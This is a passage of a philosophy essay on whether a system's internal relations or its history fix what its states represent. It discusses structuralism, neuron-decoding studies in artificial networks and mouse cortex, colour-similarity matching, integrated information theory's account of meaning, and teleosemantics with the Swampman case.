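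Successful naming is still evidence that a model has some access to its internal state, because the answer depends on that state and the model hasn't yet said anything it could infer the answer from. It isn't evidence of consciousness, and Lindsey says his experiments don't address subjective experience. A computer that checks its own memory can report that a particular cell has changed, and we don't usually take this as a sign that it feels anything.

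Naming a concept also doesn't settle what the state refers to. Suppose an experimenter switches W on at place 6, and the inhabitant reports that someone has put a thought of rain into its mind. It would say the same thing whether "rain" referred to water, to the rain variable or to the charge in a cell, because its report gets its content from the same source as the thought. The same is true of the language models. If Twin Earth had an identical network, trained on identical strings of letters by people who had never seen water, injecting its pattern for "water" would produce the same answer, and the experimenters there would also mark it correct.

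The experimenters can check a model's answer only because they know which word each pattern came from. Lindsey also injected random patterns, which came from no word. At a much higher strength, these led Opus 4.1 to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. For patterns of unknown meaning, models offered words including "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the models made these up, but the answers couldn't be checked because nobody knows what such a pattern means, or whether it means anything.

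## Do relations inside a system fix what its states represent, and do other systems share them?

An experimenter who injects patterns into a language model might forget which words they came from. She would then have only unlabeled lists of numbers, but she could still measure how similar each pattern was to the others.

Structuralists about content think that a state represents what it does because of its relations to the system's other states. If they are right, we can find out what a system's states represent without looking outside it. Two systems with the same pattern of relations would also represent the same things, even if one were made of neurons and the other of memory cells.

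### Churchland and his critics

The philosopher Paul Churchland developed a view of this kind for neural networks. Suppose a network has fifty units between its input and its output. Each unit has a level of activity, so the state of all fifty is a point in a fifty-dimensional space. As the network learns to tell faces from houses, faces come to produce points in one region of the space and houses in another. Churchland held that what a state represents depends on where its point lies in relation to the others.

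Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, continue a dispute with Churchland that began seven years earlier. Their original worry was that on such a view no two systems would ever share a content. Suppose one inhabitant of the ring world has a thermometer and a second doesn't. The first inhabitant's rain state is related to states of warmth and cold that the second lacks. If the content of a state depends on all its relations, the two can't both think that it is raining. An inhabitant couldn't even think the same thought before and after getting a thermometer. Since no two people have the same neurons and the same experience, no two would have a thought in common.

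Fodor and Lepore reject the obvious reply that the thoughts only need to be similar, not the same. They argue that similarity can't do what a theory of content should do, such as specify when a thought is true. Being in a deathbed coma is quite similar to being dead, but the thought that Nixon is dead isn't true if he is in a coma.

A theory of content should also explain what people do. Suppose the inhabitant wants to stay out of the rain and believes that it will walk into the rain unless it turns back. We expect it to turn back because the desire and the belief are both about rain. If the desire were about rain and the belief about something similar, such as mist, we would have no reason to expect this. Telling similar things apart is also a large part of what minds are for. For example, Fodor and Lepore point out that a landscape with a hungry tiger in it can look very much like one without.

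Their general point is that identical things are the same in every respect, whereas similar things are alike only in some respect, and it can matter which. This is a serious problem for a theory of thoughts, because reasoning requires the same content to occur more than once. It is less serious for a theory of experiences, because we often say that two people see roughly the same shade of blue, and this seems meaningful.

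### Comparing distances

It also isn't clear what it would mean for states of two networks of different sizes to be in similar positions. If one network has fifty units and another has eighty, their states are points in different spaces, and no unit in one corresponds to any particular unit in the other.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and a fuller paper in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell proposed comparing distances within each network's activation space. We give two networks the same inputs, measure the distances between the resulting points in each, and check whether the two lists of distances correlate.

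Suppose one inhabitant has two inner cells. Rain puts them in the state (0, 0), the lamp in (3, 0), and an empty place in (0, 4). The distance between the states for rain and the lamp is 3, for rain and the empty place 4, and for the lamp and the empty place 5. Another inhabitant has three cells, and the same three things, in the same order, put them in the states (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (1, 9, 1). The corresponding distances are 6, 8 and 10. The numbers in the cells have little in common, but each distance is exactly double the first inhabitant's, so the two inhabitants arrange rain, the lamp and the empty place in the same way.

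When Laakso and Cottrell trained different networks on the same sorting task, the networks developed similar arrangements of internal states, even if they had different numbers of units or received their inputs in different codes. This shows that we can compare the states of systems that have no parts in common. Neuroscientists now make such comparisons routinely. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) used the idea in *Representational Similarity Analysis* to relate brain recordings to computer models. However, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such a match can mislead researchers about how a system works.

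The method doesn't answer the argument about similarity, because it gives a degree of similarity and doesn't establish that two contents are the same. It also relies on the experimenter to pair the states being compared. We paired (0, 0) in one inhabitant with (1, 1, 1) in the other because we knew that rain produced both. If relations alone fix content, they have to determine the right pairing without that knowledge.

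### Ten scrambled neurons

Lässig tested whether relations inside a system can fix what its states represent, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. He measured ambiguity by the conditional entropy H(I|R), which is zero when only one interpretation fits. He argues that conscious states must have low ambiguity if they depend only on the brain, and that integrated information theory implies the same.

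Each network has 784 input neurons, one for each pixel, two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig trained a thousand networks in the standard way and another thousand with *dropout*, which switches off a random fifth of the hidden neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. He left a third thousand untrained, with their random starting connections.

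He then scrambled the order of a network's output neurons. He calculated how similar each pair of neurons was in their 50 incoming connections and put the results in a ten-by-ten table. The task was to work out from this table alone which neuron stood for which digit. He made a reference table by averaging five networks whose neurons he had left in the right order. A computer then tried all 3,628,800 possible orderings of the scrambled neurons and chose the one that brought their table closest to the reference.

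The method identified every output neuron in all ten networks that Lässig tested after training with dropout. In networks with standard training, it identified 38%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Both kinds of network classify digits about equally well, so we can't tell from a network's performance how ambiguous its neurons are in this sense. Lässig suggests that dropout makes the neurons for similar-looking digits share features, which gives each digit a more distinctive position among the others.

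If all ten digits are equally likely, the uncertainty (entropy) about which digit a neuron represents is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Perfect accuracy reduces it to zero within the test, while an accuracy of 38% guarantees only that it falls to 2.92 bits or less.

Further tests showed that the whole pattern of similarities between neurons matters. A second decoder, a neural network, learned from 800 digit networks whose neurons were labelled, and identified 75% of output neurons in the dropout networks. It did much worse when it was given only a neuron's similarity to each of the other nine, and not the similarities among those nine. The matching method also failed completely with only two neurons, because A is as similar to B as B is to A, so the table can't be used to tell them apart. Its advantage over guessing grew with each neuron that Lässig added.

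He also asked whether an input neuron's connections reveal its position in the image, measured as distance from the centre. A decoder accounted for 84% of the variation in this distance in standard networks (R² = 0.844) and 70% in dropout networks (R² = 0.695). It didn't have to distinguish left from right or top from bottom. The pixels near the edge of these images are also almost always blank, so training hardly changes their connections. The decoder might therefore have detected only which connections had changed, and nothing about how the image was laid out.

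One objection is that the reference table is itself an external decoder, and external decoders were supposed to be the problem. Lässig replies that his methods discover structure already in the networks, whereas a convention for reading image files imposes it. The results give his reply some support, because an arbitrary code would not have identified every neuron in networks that played no part in making the reference. The method also worked across networks with different hidden layers.

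But the relations only determined which neurons in different networks correspond to each other. The names of the digits still came from outside, from the labels on the five reference networks. If he had swapped the labels "3" and "7" in all five, the method would have matched the neurons just as well, but it would have called every 3 a 7.

Lässig acknowledges a related limit, which is that the quantity he measured, H(I|R, C), assumes background knowledge C, such as that the network classifies digits. He hopes that a decoder trained on many kinds of network could work out this background from the relations too. He reports that a classifier could tell from a dropout network's connections, with 99.8% accuracy, whether the network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. But the classifier was choosing between two subject matters whose relations differ, so this result doesn't show what would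 happen if two subject matters had the same relations.

### Sixteen ways to read a ring

The ring world is small enough for us to work out exactly what relations can determine. Let us give the inhabitant eight more cells, P1 to P8, one for each place. A cell has an activity of 2 when the inhabitant is at its place, 1 when the inhabitant is one step away, and 0 otherwise. If x and y are the lists of two cells' activities at the eight places, their similarity is

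cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²).

For P3 and P4, the numerator is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and the denominator is 6, so their similarity is about 0.67. Cells two steps apart have a similarity of 1/6, or about 0.17, and cells further apart have a similarity of 0.

Now suppose we lose the labels on the cells but still have the layout of the ring and the table of similarities. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the eight places to the eight cells, and an assignment fits only if cells with a similarity of 0.67 go to neighbouring places. The first cell can go to any of the eight places, and the rest can follow in either direction round the ring, so 8 × 2 = 16 assignments fit.

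So the similarities rule out nearly every assignment, but they don't narrow down what any single cell represents. Each cell goes to each of the eight places in two of the 16 remaining assignments, so our uncertainty about what it represents is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as without the table.

The cell W, which is on only at place 3, can serve as a mark. Its similarity is 0.82 to P3, 0.41 to P2 and P4, and 0 to the rest, so the cell most similar to W must be assigned to the place that has the rain. This leaves two assignments, the true one and its mirror image, which swaps place 2 with 4, 1 with 5, and 8 with 6. The mirror image leaves places 3 and 7 unchanged, so P3 and P7 are no longer ambiguous. Each of the other six cells still has one bit of ambiguity.

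Adding a cell for brightness, B, leaves only the true assignment. B is most similar to P4, and the mirror image would put the lamp at place 2, where there isn't one. Ruling out the mirror image this way depends on where the lamp is, and a unique assignment also requires the lamp to differ from the rain. If the lamp stood at place 7, directly opposite the rain, the mirror image would still fit. If place 4 had more rain instead of a lamp, we could swap places 3 and 4 without changing anything in the table.

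Each cell now has a definite place, but we still can't tell from the table that the mark at place 3 is rain. In the courtyard with eight rooms, a radio is audible only in room 3, and a cat in room 4 warms the rooms around it. A creature that walked from room to room could have ten cells with exactly the same similarities, but its W would be on when it heard the radio, and its B would show how warm it was. If rain and radio were equally likely and the only possible readings of W, one bit of ambiguity would remain.

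More relations would rule out some alternatives. For example, if rain drains the inhabitant's energy and the radio doesn't, a cell for energy would distinguish them. But we can imagine a radio that drains energy at the same rate as rain. This is a limited version of Newman's objection. Even if we allow only real causal relations, structure alone doesn't determine which things stand in those relations. Philosophers who explain representation by structural resemblance face the same difficulty, which Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, calls the non-uniqueness problem.

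### Tilted lines in a mouse's brain

Many cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle. A line turned through 180 degrees looks the same, so the angles form a circle. Sorting the cells by preferred angle into eight classes, 22.5 degrees apart, gives a ring like the inhabitant's.

Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, asks whether a neuron's relations to other neurons are enough to reveal which angle it prefers. He used published recordings of 12,894 neurons from a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, all made while the mouse watched the same film clips. He calculated the correlation between each pair of neurons' responses to the film. He then trained a decoder to estimate each neuron's preferred angle from the correlations among 512 neurons, with no information about the film. He gave the decoder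 the preferred angles of half of the neurons for training and tested it on the other half.

The decoder's estimates were off by 25 degrees on average, compared with 45 for random guessing and 41 for always guessing the single best angle. It correctly classified 79% of neurons by whether their preferred angle was closer to horizontal or to vertical, while always giving the more common answer would be right for 56%. Its average error was 19 degrees for neurons that preferred a nearly horizontal or vertical line, but close to chance for those that preferred a diagonal.

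The decoder also estimated which part of the screen each neuron responded to, accounting for 23% of the variation in these positions. These results are a little less direct because the correct positions came from a computer model of the mouse's neurons rather than from the neurons themselves.

When Lässig averaged the correlations within and between the eight classes, he found nearly the same table as in the ring world. Neighbouring angles had similar responses, and the pattern was almost the same all the way round. He then removed every departure from perfect circular symmetry and tried all 40,320 ways of labelling the classes. The best match was always one of the 16 that keep neighbouring angles next to each other, but it was no more likely than a guess to give any particular class its correct angle. When he left the departures in, the true labelling fitted best.

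One position on the mouse's ring differs from the rest. In the primary visual cortex, the neurons that preferred the most common angle, 90 degrees, responded more like one another than the neurons in any other class did. Their greater number alone didn't explain this, because the decoder still worked when Lässig gave it equal numbers of neurons from every class.

A single mark would also help explain why the two diagonals are hard to tell apart. If the only departure from symmetry is a peak at 90 degrees, a mirror image that swaps the diagonals fits as well as the true labelling, just as places 2 and 4 were interchangeable before we added the lamp. The true labelling did fit best when Lässig averaged over whole classes, so the correlations must contain some information that distinguishes the diagonals, but apparently too little to classify individual neurons.

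He tested the mark in simulated neurons, because his way of removing it from the real recordings gave the decoder information about the right answers. When the simulated ring was perfectly uniform, the decoder recovered the order of the angles but not which angle was which. When he added a component that made neurons near 90 degrees respond more alike, the decoder estimated the angles to within about 4 degrees in all 15 runs. That accuracy is surprising, because if the component is the same on both sides of 90 degrees, it can't distinguish the diagonals. In that case, some other asymmetry in the simulated data must have helped, which makes the simulation weaker evidence that the mark alone is enough.

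The decoder was trained and tested on neurons from the same mouse, so Lässig also looked at 33 other mice that had all seen the same moving stripes. When a decoder trained on some of these mice was given correlations from within a single new mouse, its estimates were no better than always guessing the best single angle. It did better, with errors between 35 and 39 degrees, when he mixed neurons from several new mice. But correlations between neurons in different mice exist only because researchers showed the animals the same stripes and compared the recordings, so they aren't relations inside any brain. The results from mixed neurons show that mice have similar types of neuron, but they don't help to show that relations within one brain fix what its neurons represent.

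Lässig attributes the failure with single mice to the small number of neurons recorded from each. The large data set had more neurons per mouse. There, a decoder limited to neurons from one recording session had an average error of 31 degrees, so relations within one brain carry some information about angle. It is an open question whether the same relations carry it in different brains.

Both studies are preprints by one independent researcher, so we should treat the numbers as provisional. Both also relied on labels, a limitation that better data wouldn't remove. The digit study needed five labelled networks, and the mouse study needed thousands of labelled neurons. A mouse has no labelled neurons to learn from, and the experiment doesn't show that its brain uses the correlations the decoder used.

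### Matching colours without labels

We can compare two systems without labels if we only want to know which of their states correspond. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, did this with people's judgements about colour. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green, to rate how different the two colours looked in pairs drawn from a set of 93.

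Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time to get a full table of differences. They then used a computer program to match the colours in two groups' tables, without giving it any information about which rows stood for the same colour. The program calculated the pairing that best preserved the differences. If two colours looked very different to one group, their partners should look very different to the other. The researchers used the names of the colours only afterwards, to check the result.

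Between two groups with typical vision, the method matched an average of 51% of colours to the same colour in the other group, compared with 1.1% by chance. The correct colour was among the five best candidates 94% of the time. The method did about as well between two groups of colour-blind people, matching 57% correctly, but it matched only 3.8% correctly between a typical group and a colour-blind group.

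The match failed even though the tables of the two kinds of group were quite similar overall. Their correlation was 0.66 in the example that Kawakita and colleagues describe in detail. That would be considerable agreement in Laakso and Cottrell's kind of comparison, which takes the pairing as given. Without a given pairing, the differences in how red and green relate to each other and to everything else were apparently enough to prevent a match.

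The successful matches bear on the old question of whether one person's red could look like another person's green. If colours formed a uniform ring, we could rotate or flip them without changing any of their relations, so comparing relations couldn't reveal the swap. The colour judgements are uneven enough to make most such swaps detectable, at least between groups. The study doesn't show that any two individuals match, because a full table for one person would require about 4,000 judgements.

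Kawakita and colleagues regard matching relations as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. One reason is that the same method can match people with typical vision to a language model. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that GPT-4's judgements matched those of people with typical vision but not those of colour-blind people. This doesn't show that GPT-4, unlike colour-blind people, sees colours as most people do, because the model learned from text written mostly by people with typical vision and its judgements reflect how they describe colours.

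In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, Allen does not accept that matching structures give us the same experiences, or that a difference in structure can easily be confined to one colour. If relations make a colour experience what it is, someone who sees red differently from us has different relations among all their colour experiences, and so sees every other colour differently too. Fodor and Lepore raise the same worry about the thermometer.

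### How far is content peculiar to one system?

The matching experiments suggest an answer to that worry. No two dropout networks have exactly the same table of similarities, but the right ordering fits so much better than the alternatives that each output neuron in one network has a definite counterpart in the other. We could say that two states have the same content when they are counterparts. Whether they are counterparts needn't be a matter of degree, even though how well the two structures fit is. The inhabitant with a thermometer and the inhabitant without one could then have the same thought that it is raining, since their other cells would match even though the thermometer's cell would have no counterpart.

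This works only where one match is clearly better than the rest. In the networks with standard training, many orderings fitted almost equally well, so calling one neuron the counterpart of another would often be arbitrary. Any two structures also have some best match, however bad, so we would need a rule for when a match is good enough. That rule would have to be about relations that affect what the systems do, since the relations in an experimenter's table may not.

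If we accept an account like this, how widely systems share a content is a factual question, and the answer varies from case to case. Two networks that learned the same task and perform it equally well may have closely matching structures or quite different ones, depending on how they learned. At least on average, people with typical colour vision seem to share one structure and colour-blind people another. Two inhabitants that grew up in the same ring world with the same senses could well have matching states, even if the host computer stored those states in quite different ways.

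A simulated being could also share this kind of content with people outside the simulation. If its brain were a faithful simulation of a human brain, the relations among its colour experiences would be the same as in the original, so its experience of red could have the same content as a human's.

Different systems can too easily share the same internal relations. The creature in the courtyard has the same relations among its states as the ring world's inhabitant, although it has never encountered rain. So does the copy that drives the cart between real gardens, where the rain is water. This is the opposite of what Fodor and Lepore feared, which was that nobody would have the same contents as anybody else. An internalist can accept this and say that all three share a narrow content, roughly that the thing that happens just before the brightest or warmest place is happening now. That content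 is too thin to be what we ordinarily mean by a thought about rain, though a richer set of relations would make it less thin.

Collins proposes that a state's causal history determines what it refers to, while the structure it belongs to determines how it represents that thing. The inhabitant and its copy in the cart would then represent their different kinds of rain in the same way, and only what their states refer to would depend on where each had lived.

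## Does content depend on a system's present structure or on its history?

Suppose engineers build two conscious inhabitants, alike in every part and connection, each in its own ring world. The first has walked round its circle for forty years. The second came into existence a moment ago, in exactly the state the first had reached. Both are standing in the rain at place 3 with W on. If what a state represents depends only on the system's present structure, the two inhabitants have the same thoughts. If it depends on history, the second may have no thoughts.

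Collins proposes a compromise in which content depends partly on history and partly on present structure. Before accepting it, we should consider each answer on its own. A detailed case for present structure comes from integrated information theory, and the case for history comes from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and usually has that function because of what happened in the past.

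### The meaning is the feeling

IIT identifies an experience with the causal structure of a complex, the set of elements that has the experience. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) extends the theory to meaning. In the current version of IIT, the causal structure has two kinds of component. A *distinction* is a group of units whose present state constrains the complex's previous and next states, beyond what the group's parts do separately. A *relation* is an overlap between the causes or effects of distinctions. Each component has a value φ, which measures how much would be lost by dividing it, and the sum of these values, Φ, is the quantity of experience.

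Mayner and colleagues claim that this structure fully accounts for how an experience feels, and that an experience's meaning to its subject is how it feels. On their view, a distant sound or a bout of nausea means exactly what it feels like. The sound needn't have an external source, because nothing outside the complex contributes to its meaning.

Negro (2023), in *Consciousness and Content from the Perspective of the Integrated Information Theory*, argues that this makes IIT a form of phenomenal intentionality, the view that Horgan and Tienson defend. Most other leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness take a representation as given and try to explain what makes it conscious, for example that the brain broadcasts it to many other systems. They therefore need a separate account of content, such as teleosemantics. Negro argues that anyone who becomes more confident in IIT should also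 become more confident in phenomenal intentionality, but doesn't argue that IIT is true.

Mayner and colleagues illustrate their view with two model networks, B1 and B2. Each has 13 on-off units in three layers. The eight units in the first layer mostly copy an input of eight ones and zeros. The four units in the second layer are pattern detectors. Each receives signals from five neighbouring units in the first layer and tends to switch on if they form certain patterns. The single unit in the third layer responds if any detector is on. The networks differ only in the patterns their detectors respond to. In B1, these are short line segments: 01110, 01100 and 00110. In B2, they are patterns with an odd number of ones in the centre: 01110 and 00100.

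When the input was 01110011, both networks reached the same state, because 01110 is on both lists. Their causal structures still differed, since B1's detector would also have responded to 01100 and B2's would not. Mayner and colleagues conclude that B1 interprets the input as a segment and B2 as a centred odd pattern, although a recording of the networks' activity would show no difference. On this view, the activity patterns compared in the mouse experiments have no meaning by themselves.

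So "present structure" includes what each unit would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. This raises Maudlin's puzzle about idle parts again, because it seems strange that a pattern the detector never received should affect what the network feels now. A defender of IIT can answer that a unit has its causal powers now, whether or not it is using them. Even when B1 was cut off from all input and every unit was off, Mayner and colleagues found 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, although they could calculate only part of the structure.

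The creature in the courtyard has its W on when it hears a radio. IIT also implies that if the creature's entire causal structure matched the inhabitant's, the two would have the same experience with the same meaning. If the inhabitant felt wet, the creature would feel wet too. To work out from the structure which feeling they shared, someone would have to produce an account of wetness like the ones Mayner and colleagues cite for why space feels extended and why time seems to flow.

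### How much of an experience does the rain trigger?

If the complex supplies all the meaning, a stimulus can only trigger an experience, much as pressing a piano key produces a note that the piano was already able to play. Mayner and colleagues measure this with a *triggering coefficient*. Let p be the probability that a unit, or a group of units, is in its present state given the stimulus that arrived. Let q be the average probability of that state over all possible stimuli, treated as equally likely. If p is at least as large as q, the coefficient is

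t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q).

If p is smaller than q, t is 0. The numerator measures how much the stimulus raised the probability of the state. The denominator is the largest value the numerator can take, reached when p = 1. So t is 0 if the stimulus did nothing to bring about the state, and 1 if it guaranteed the state.

Suppose the ring world can send the inhabitant four stimuli, which are rain, lamplight, fog and nothing. W is slightly unreliable, so it switches on with probability 0.9 in response to rain and 0.1 in response to each of the others. Then q = (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. If W switches on in the rain,

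t = log₂(0.9/0.3) / log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.58/1.74 ≈ 0.91.

The rain was therefore nearly sufficient to switch W on. If W switches on in lamplight instead, p is only 0.1, which is below q, so t is 0. Unplugging the sensor also makes t 0, because p then equals q whatever the stimulus. Rain falls at only one of the eight places, but this doesn't affect t. The formula treats the stimuli as equally likely because it measures the effect of the rain on W, not how often the two occur together.

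Mayner and colleagues multiply each component's φ by its triggering coefficient and add up the results. They call the total *perceptual richness*, the amount of the experience that the stimulus triggered. A waking perception typically has many coefficients close to 1, while in a dream they are close to 0. When the input to B1 contained a segment, the coefficient for its top unit was 0.83.

The triggering coefficient doesn't measure whether an experience is accurate. If W misfires at place 3 while the sensor is unplugged, t is 0 even though it is raining there. A stimulus can also trigger an experience of something that doesn't exist.

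### How can an intrinsic meaning fit the world?

Mayner and colleagues exposed B1 to several environments. In one, a process regularly produced segments of three ones. In another, the only processes produced segments of two, which occasionally overlapped to look like a segment of three. In a third, the input was random. In the examples they compared, the input 01110 put B1 into the same state with the same causal structure each time, so the theory implies that the experience would also be the same. But only the first environment contained anything that an experience of a three-unit segment could refer to, because in the other two the segment appeared by coincidence.

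If perception is the system's own interpretation of a stimulus, we need to explain why our experiences fit our surroundings so well. Mayner and colleagues appeal to adaptation. Evolution, development and learning shaped our brains' connections in a world of surfaces, animals and faces, so our brains can produce experiences that suit such things. We can compare a brain to a key, whose shape does not depend on what is around it, even though a locksmith cut it to fit a lock. A piece of metal that acquired the same shape by accident would open the door just as well. Similarly, history explains why the brain has its connections, but on this view it is not part of what an experience means.

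To measure the fit, Mayner and colleagues first define *perceptual differentiation* as the richness of everything a sequence of stimuli triggers, counting each component only once. Suppose rain triggers components worth 8 in total, lamplight triggers components worth 9, and components worth 5 occur in both cases with the same values. The perceptual differentiation is 8 + 9 − 5 = 12. *Matching* is how much more differentiation, on average, stimuli from an environment produce than random stimuli do. If random sequences of the same length scored 10, matching would be 2. The full definition uses whichever stretch of the sequence gives the largest difference, because a long enough random sequence would include every possible stimulus.

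Mayner and colleagues tested this measure by presenting the networks B1 and B2 with 32 sequences of four stimuli from an environment rich in segments and 32 from one rich in centred odd patterns. B1 matched the first environment better than B2 did, and B2 matched the second better. These differences were statistically significant but unsurprising, because the researchers had designed each network to detect the patterns common in one of the environments. Neither network learned anything, so the test shows that the measure can detect a good fit but doesn't show that adaptation produces one. The researchers also assumed for the demonstration that the networks were integrated enough to count, without checking this for every state.

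Nobody can calculate these structures for a human brain, so researchers use the variety of its activity as a substitute. In earlier work that Mayner and colleagues summarise, a film produced more varied activity in people's cortex than either television noise or the same film in scrambled order. Clips that viewers found more meaningful also produced more varied activity. These results fit the idea of matching, but a defender of teleosemantics would expect them too, since neither evolution nor learning has given us much reason to distinguish one burst of noise from another.

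This account also applies to communication. In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) imagine that Alice sees a house on fire and texts Bob. Engineers can use Claude Shannon's theory of information to send her message efficiently and correct errors, but the theory doesn't cover what the message means. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi argue that Alice communicates her meaning only if the message triggers a causal structure in Bob similar to her own. So an inhabitant of the ring world could share the meaning of "rain" with one of us if its brain had a similar structure to ours, even though it had never encountered water.

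IIT has more trouble explaining how an experience can be wrong. Mayner and colleagues say that when B1 detects a segment in random noise, there is nothing for the percept to refer to. That doesn't make the percept false, since a percept can be false only if it represents the environment as being a certain way. Horgan and Tienson would say that some experiences do this just by feeling as they do, as when a picture looks crooked. A defender of IIT could agree, but would need to explain how a structure of causes and effects within the complex sets a condition that something outside it can meet or fail to meet.

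### What a state is for

Teleosemantics has an answer to the problem of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces the problem with a crude causal theory, on which a mental state represents whatever causes states of that type. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. Like an account based on correlation, the theory rules out error, because if a fox caused her "cat" thought, then such thoughts mean "cat or small fox" and Joan was right.

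We can avoid this result if a state represents what it has the function of indicating, because things often fail to perform their functions. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. On the usual account, it has this function because secreting melatonin helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which is partly why we have pineal glands. Learning can also give a state a function, if an animal keeps a response because it was rewarded. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander apply this idea to representation, but they disagree about which functions matter.

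Suppose that inhabitants of the ring world who survive long enough make copies of themselves with small random changes. In some copies, W switches on in the rain and makes the inhabitant turn round. These inhabitants lose less energy than the others, and after many generations every inhabitant has a W that works this way. W now has the function of switching on in the rain. If a fault switches it on at place 6, it represents rain where there is none, so the inhabitant is wrong.

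Selection or learning has to give W its function, because teleosemantics is meant to explain how anything comes to represent something in the first place. If the programmers simply installed W to detect rain, it would have a function only in the way that a trackpad does. Its content would come from their intentions, and we would then have to explain how those intentions came to be about rain.

Dretske thought that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he noticed that this can leave the content unclear. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. We could say that their inner magnets have then misrepresented the direction of the mud, but if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Similarly, W indicates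 rain by indicating that a 1 has arrived on the signal line, so we could describe its function in either way. Dretske suggested that only a creature that could learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing would definitely represent it, but philosophers dispute whether this is enough.

Neander solves the problem by asking which response was a means to the other. Selection favoured a W that responded to the signal because this was a way of responding to rain, not the other way round. So W represents the rain. This reason for choosing the rain variable over the signal is better than the rule of charity we used earlier, because it doesn't assume that the inhabitant's thoughts are mostly true.

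Neander's theory also helps decide whether W represents "rain", "place 3" or "just before the lamp". She argues that evolution can select a system only for a sensitivity it has. If the rain moved to place 6, W would switch on there, so it is sensitive to the rain and not to place 3 or the lamp.

Millikan pays more attention to how the rest of the system uses a state. For example, a frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, but snapping has helped frogs survive only when the thing was food, so Millikan concludes that the state that makes the frog snap represents frog food. Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can't detect whether a thing is nutritious. On Millikan's theory, W would represent a drain on the inhabitant's energy, because turning round helped only when there was such a drain. If the programmers made the rain harmless,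 W would be wrong at place 3 on Millikan's theory but right on Neander's.

Papineau begins with desires, each of which represents the result it has the function of producing. A belief then represents, roughly, the condition under which acting on that belief would satisfy the desire. If the inhabitant turns round because it wants to save energy and because W is on, this theory also suggests that W represents a drain.

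Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu makes Millikan's emphasis on use seem odd. The kimu are imaginary creatures that enjoy seeing red, which leads them to climb a hill every morning. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Seeing red has helped the kimu only by keeping them away from snorf, so Millikan's theory implies that the state red things produce in them represents a place without snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would join a crowd of them if somebody planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts this implication, which may be acceptable for a state that merely guides behaviour but is less plausible for an experience. Neander's theory fits perception better, because an inhabitant that feels cold drops on its skin seems to be experiencing rain and not a fall in its energy supply.

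### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp, destroying his body as he stood nearby and, by pure chance, turning the tree into a perfect physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise anyone, because he had never met anyone, and that his words meant nothing. But Davidson allowed that Swampman could come to have thoughts once he acquired the right kind of history.

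Davidson's theory was historical but not teleological. The usual forms of teleosemantics imply the same thing about Swampman, because nothing in his brain has a history of selection or learning. Many people find this very hard to believe, especially because Swampman would answer their questions as intelligently as Davidson did.

Some defenders of teleosemantics reply that our intuitions mislead us. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the product of selection, so we assume out of habit that Swampman's eyes have functions, and then that his brain states have contents. This reply is more convincing about eyes than about experiences. If consciousness depends only on the body's present state, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a ripe tomato. Presumably something then seems red to him, which looks like content. Dretske would deny that consciousness depends only on the body's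 present state. Neander and Papineau accept that a creature could be conscious without representing anything, but it is hard to see what a sensation of red would be like if nothing seemed red.

Millikan and Neander also compare representation to water. In 1700, people could easily have imagined water that wasn't H2O, but they would have been imagining something impossible. If representation is by nature the product of a certain kind of history, we make the same mistake when we imagine that Swampman has thoughts. Biologists already classify some things by their history. For example, an animal that formed by chance wouldn't be the offspring of any other animal, however closely it resembled one.

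Papineau replies instead that his theory is about what representation is in the actual world, so it doesn't matter whether Swampman would have thoughts in some merely possible world. Schulte objects that if there could be representation without selection, then representation can't just *be* a matter of selection. Computers also raise a difficulty for Papineau's reply. Lightning will never produce a Swampman, but engineers can start a program in any state its memory can hold. If artificial beings can be conscious, somebody might create one with no past, and we would have to decide whether it had thoughts.

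Other philosophers keep the idea of function but drop the requirement of a history. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, W can represent rain as soon as the inhabitant exists, if indicating rain would help the inhabitant survive, and Swampman can have thoughts immediately. This theory of functions has met heavy criticism. It also doesn't support the historical answer, because it makes content depend on what would help the inhabitant in its present surroundings.

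### The same cases for both theories

We can't use a simulated being on an ordinary computer to compare the theories, because IIT's proponents deny that it would be a subject of experience. So we should use the inhabitant described earlier whose brain is outside the simulation and has components connected as neurons are. Teleosemantics doesn't require this change, because parts made of different materials can have the same function. If selection within a program counts as selection, a simulated inhabitant could have states with content even if it felt nothing.

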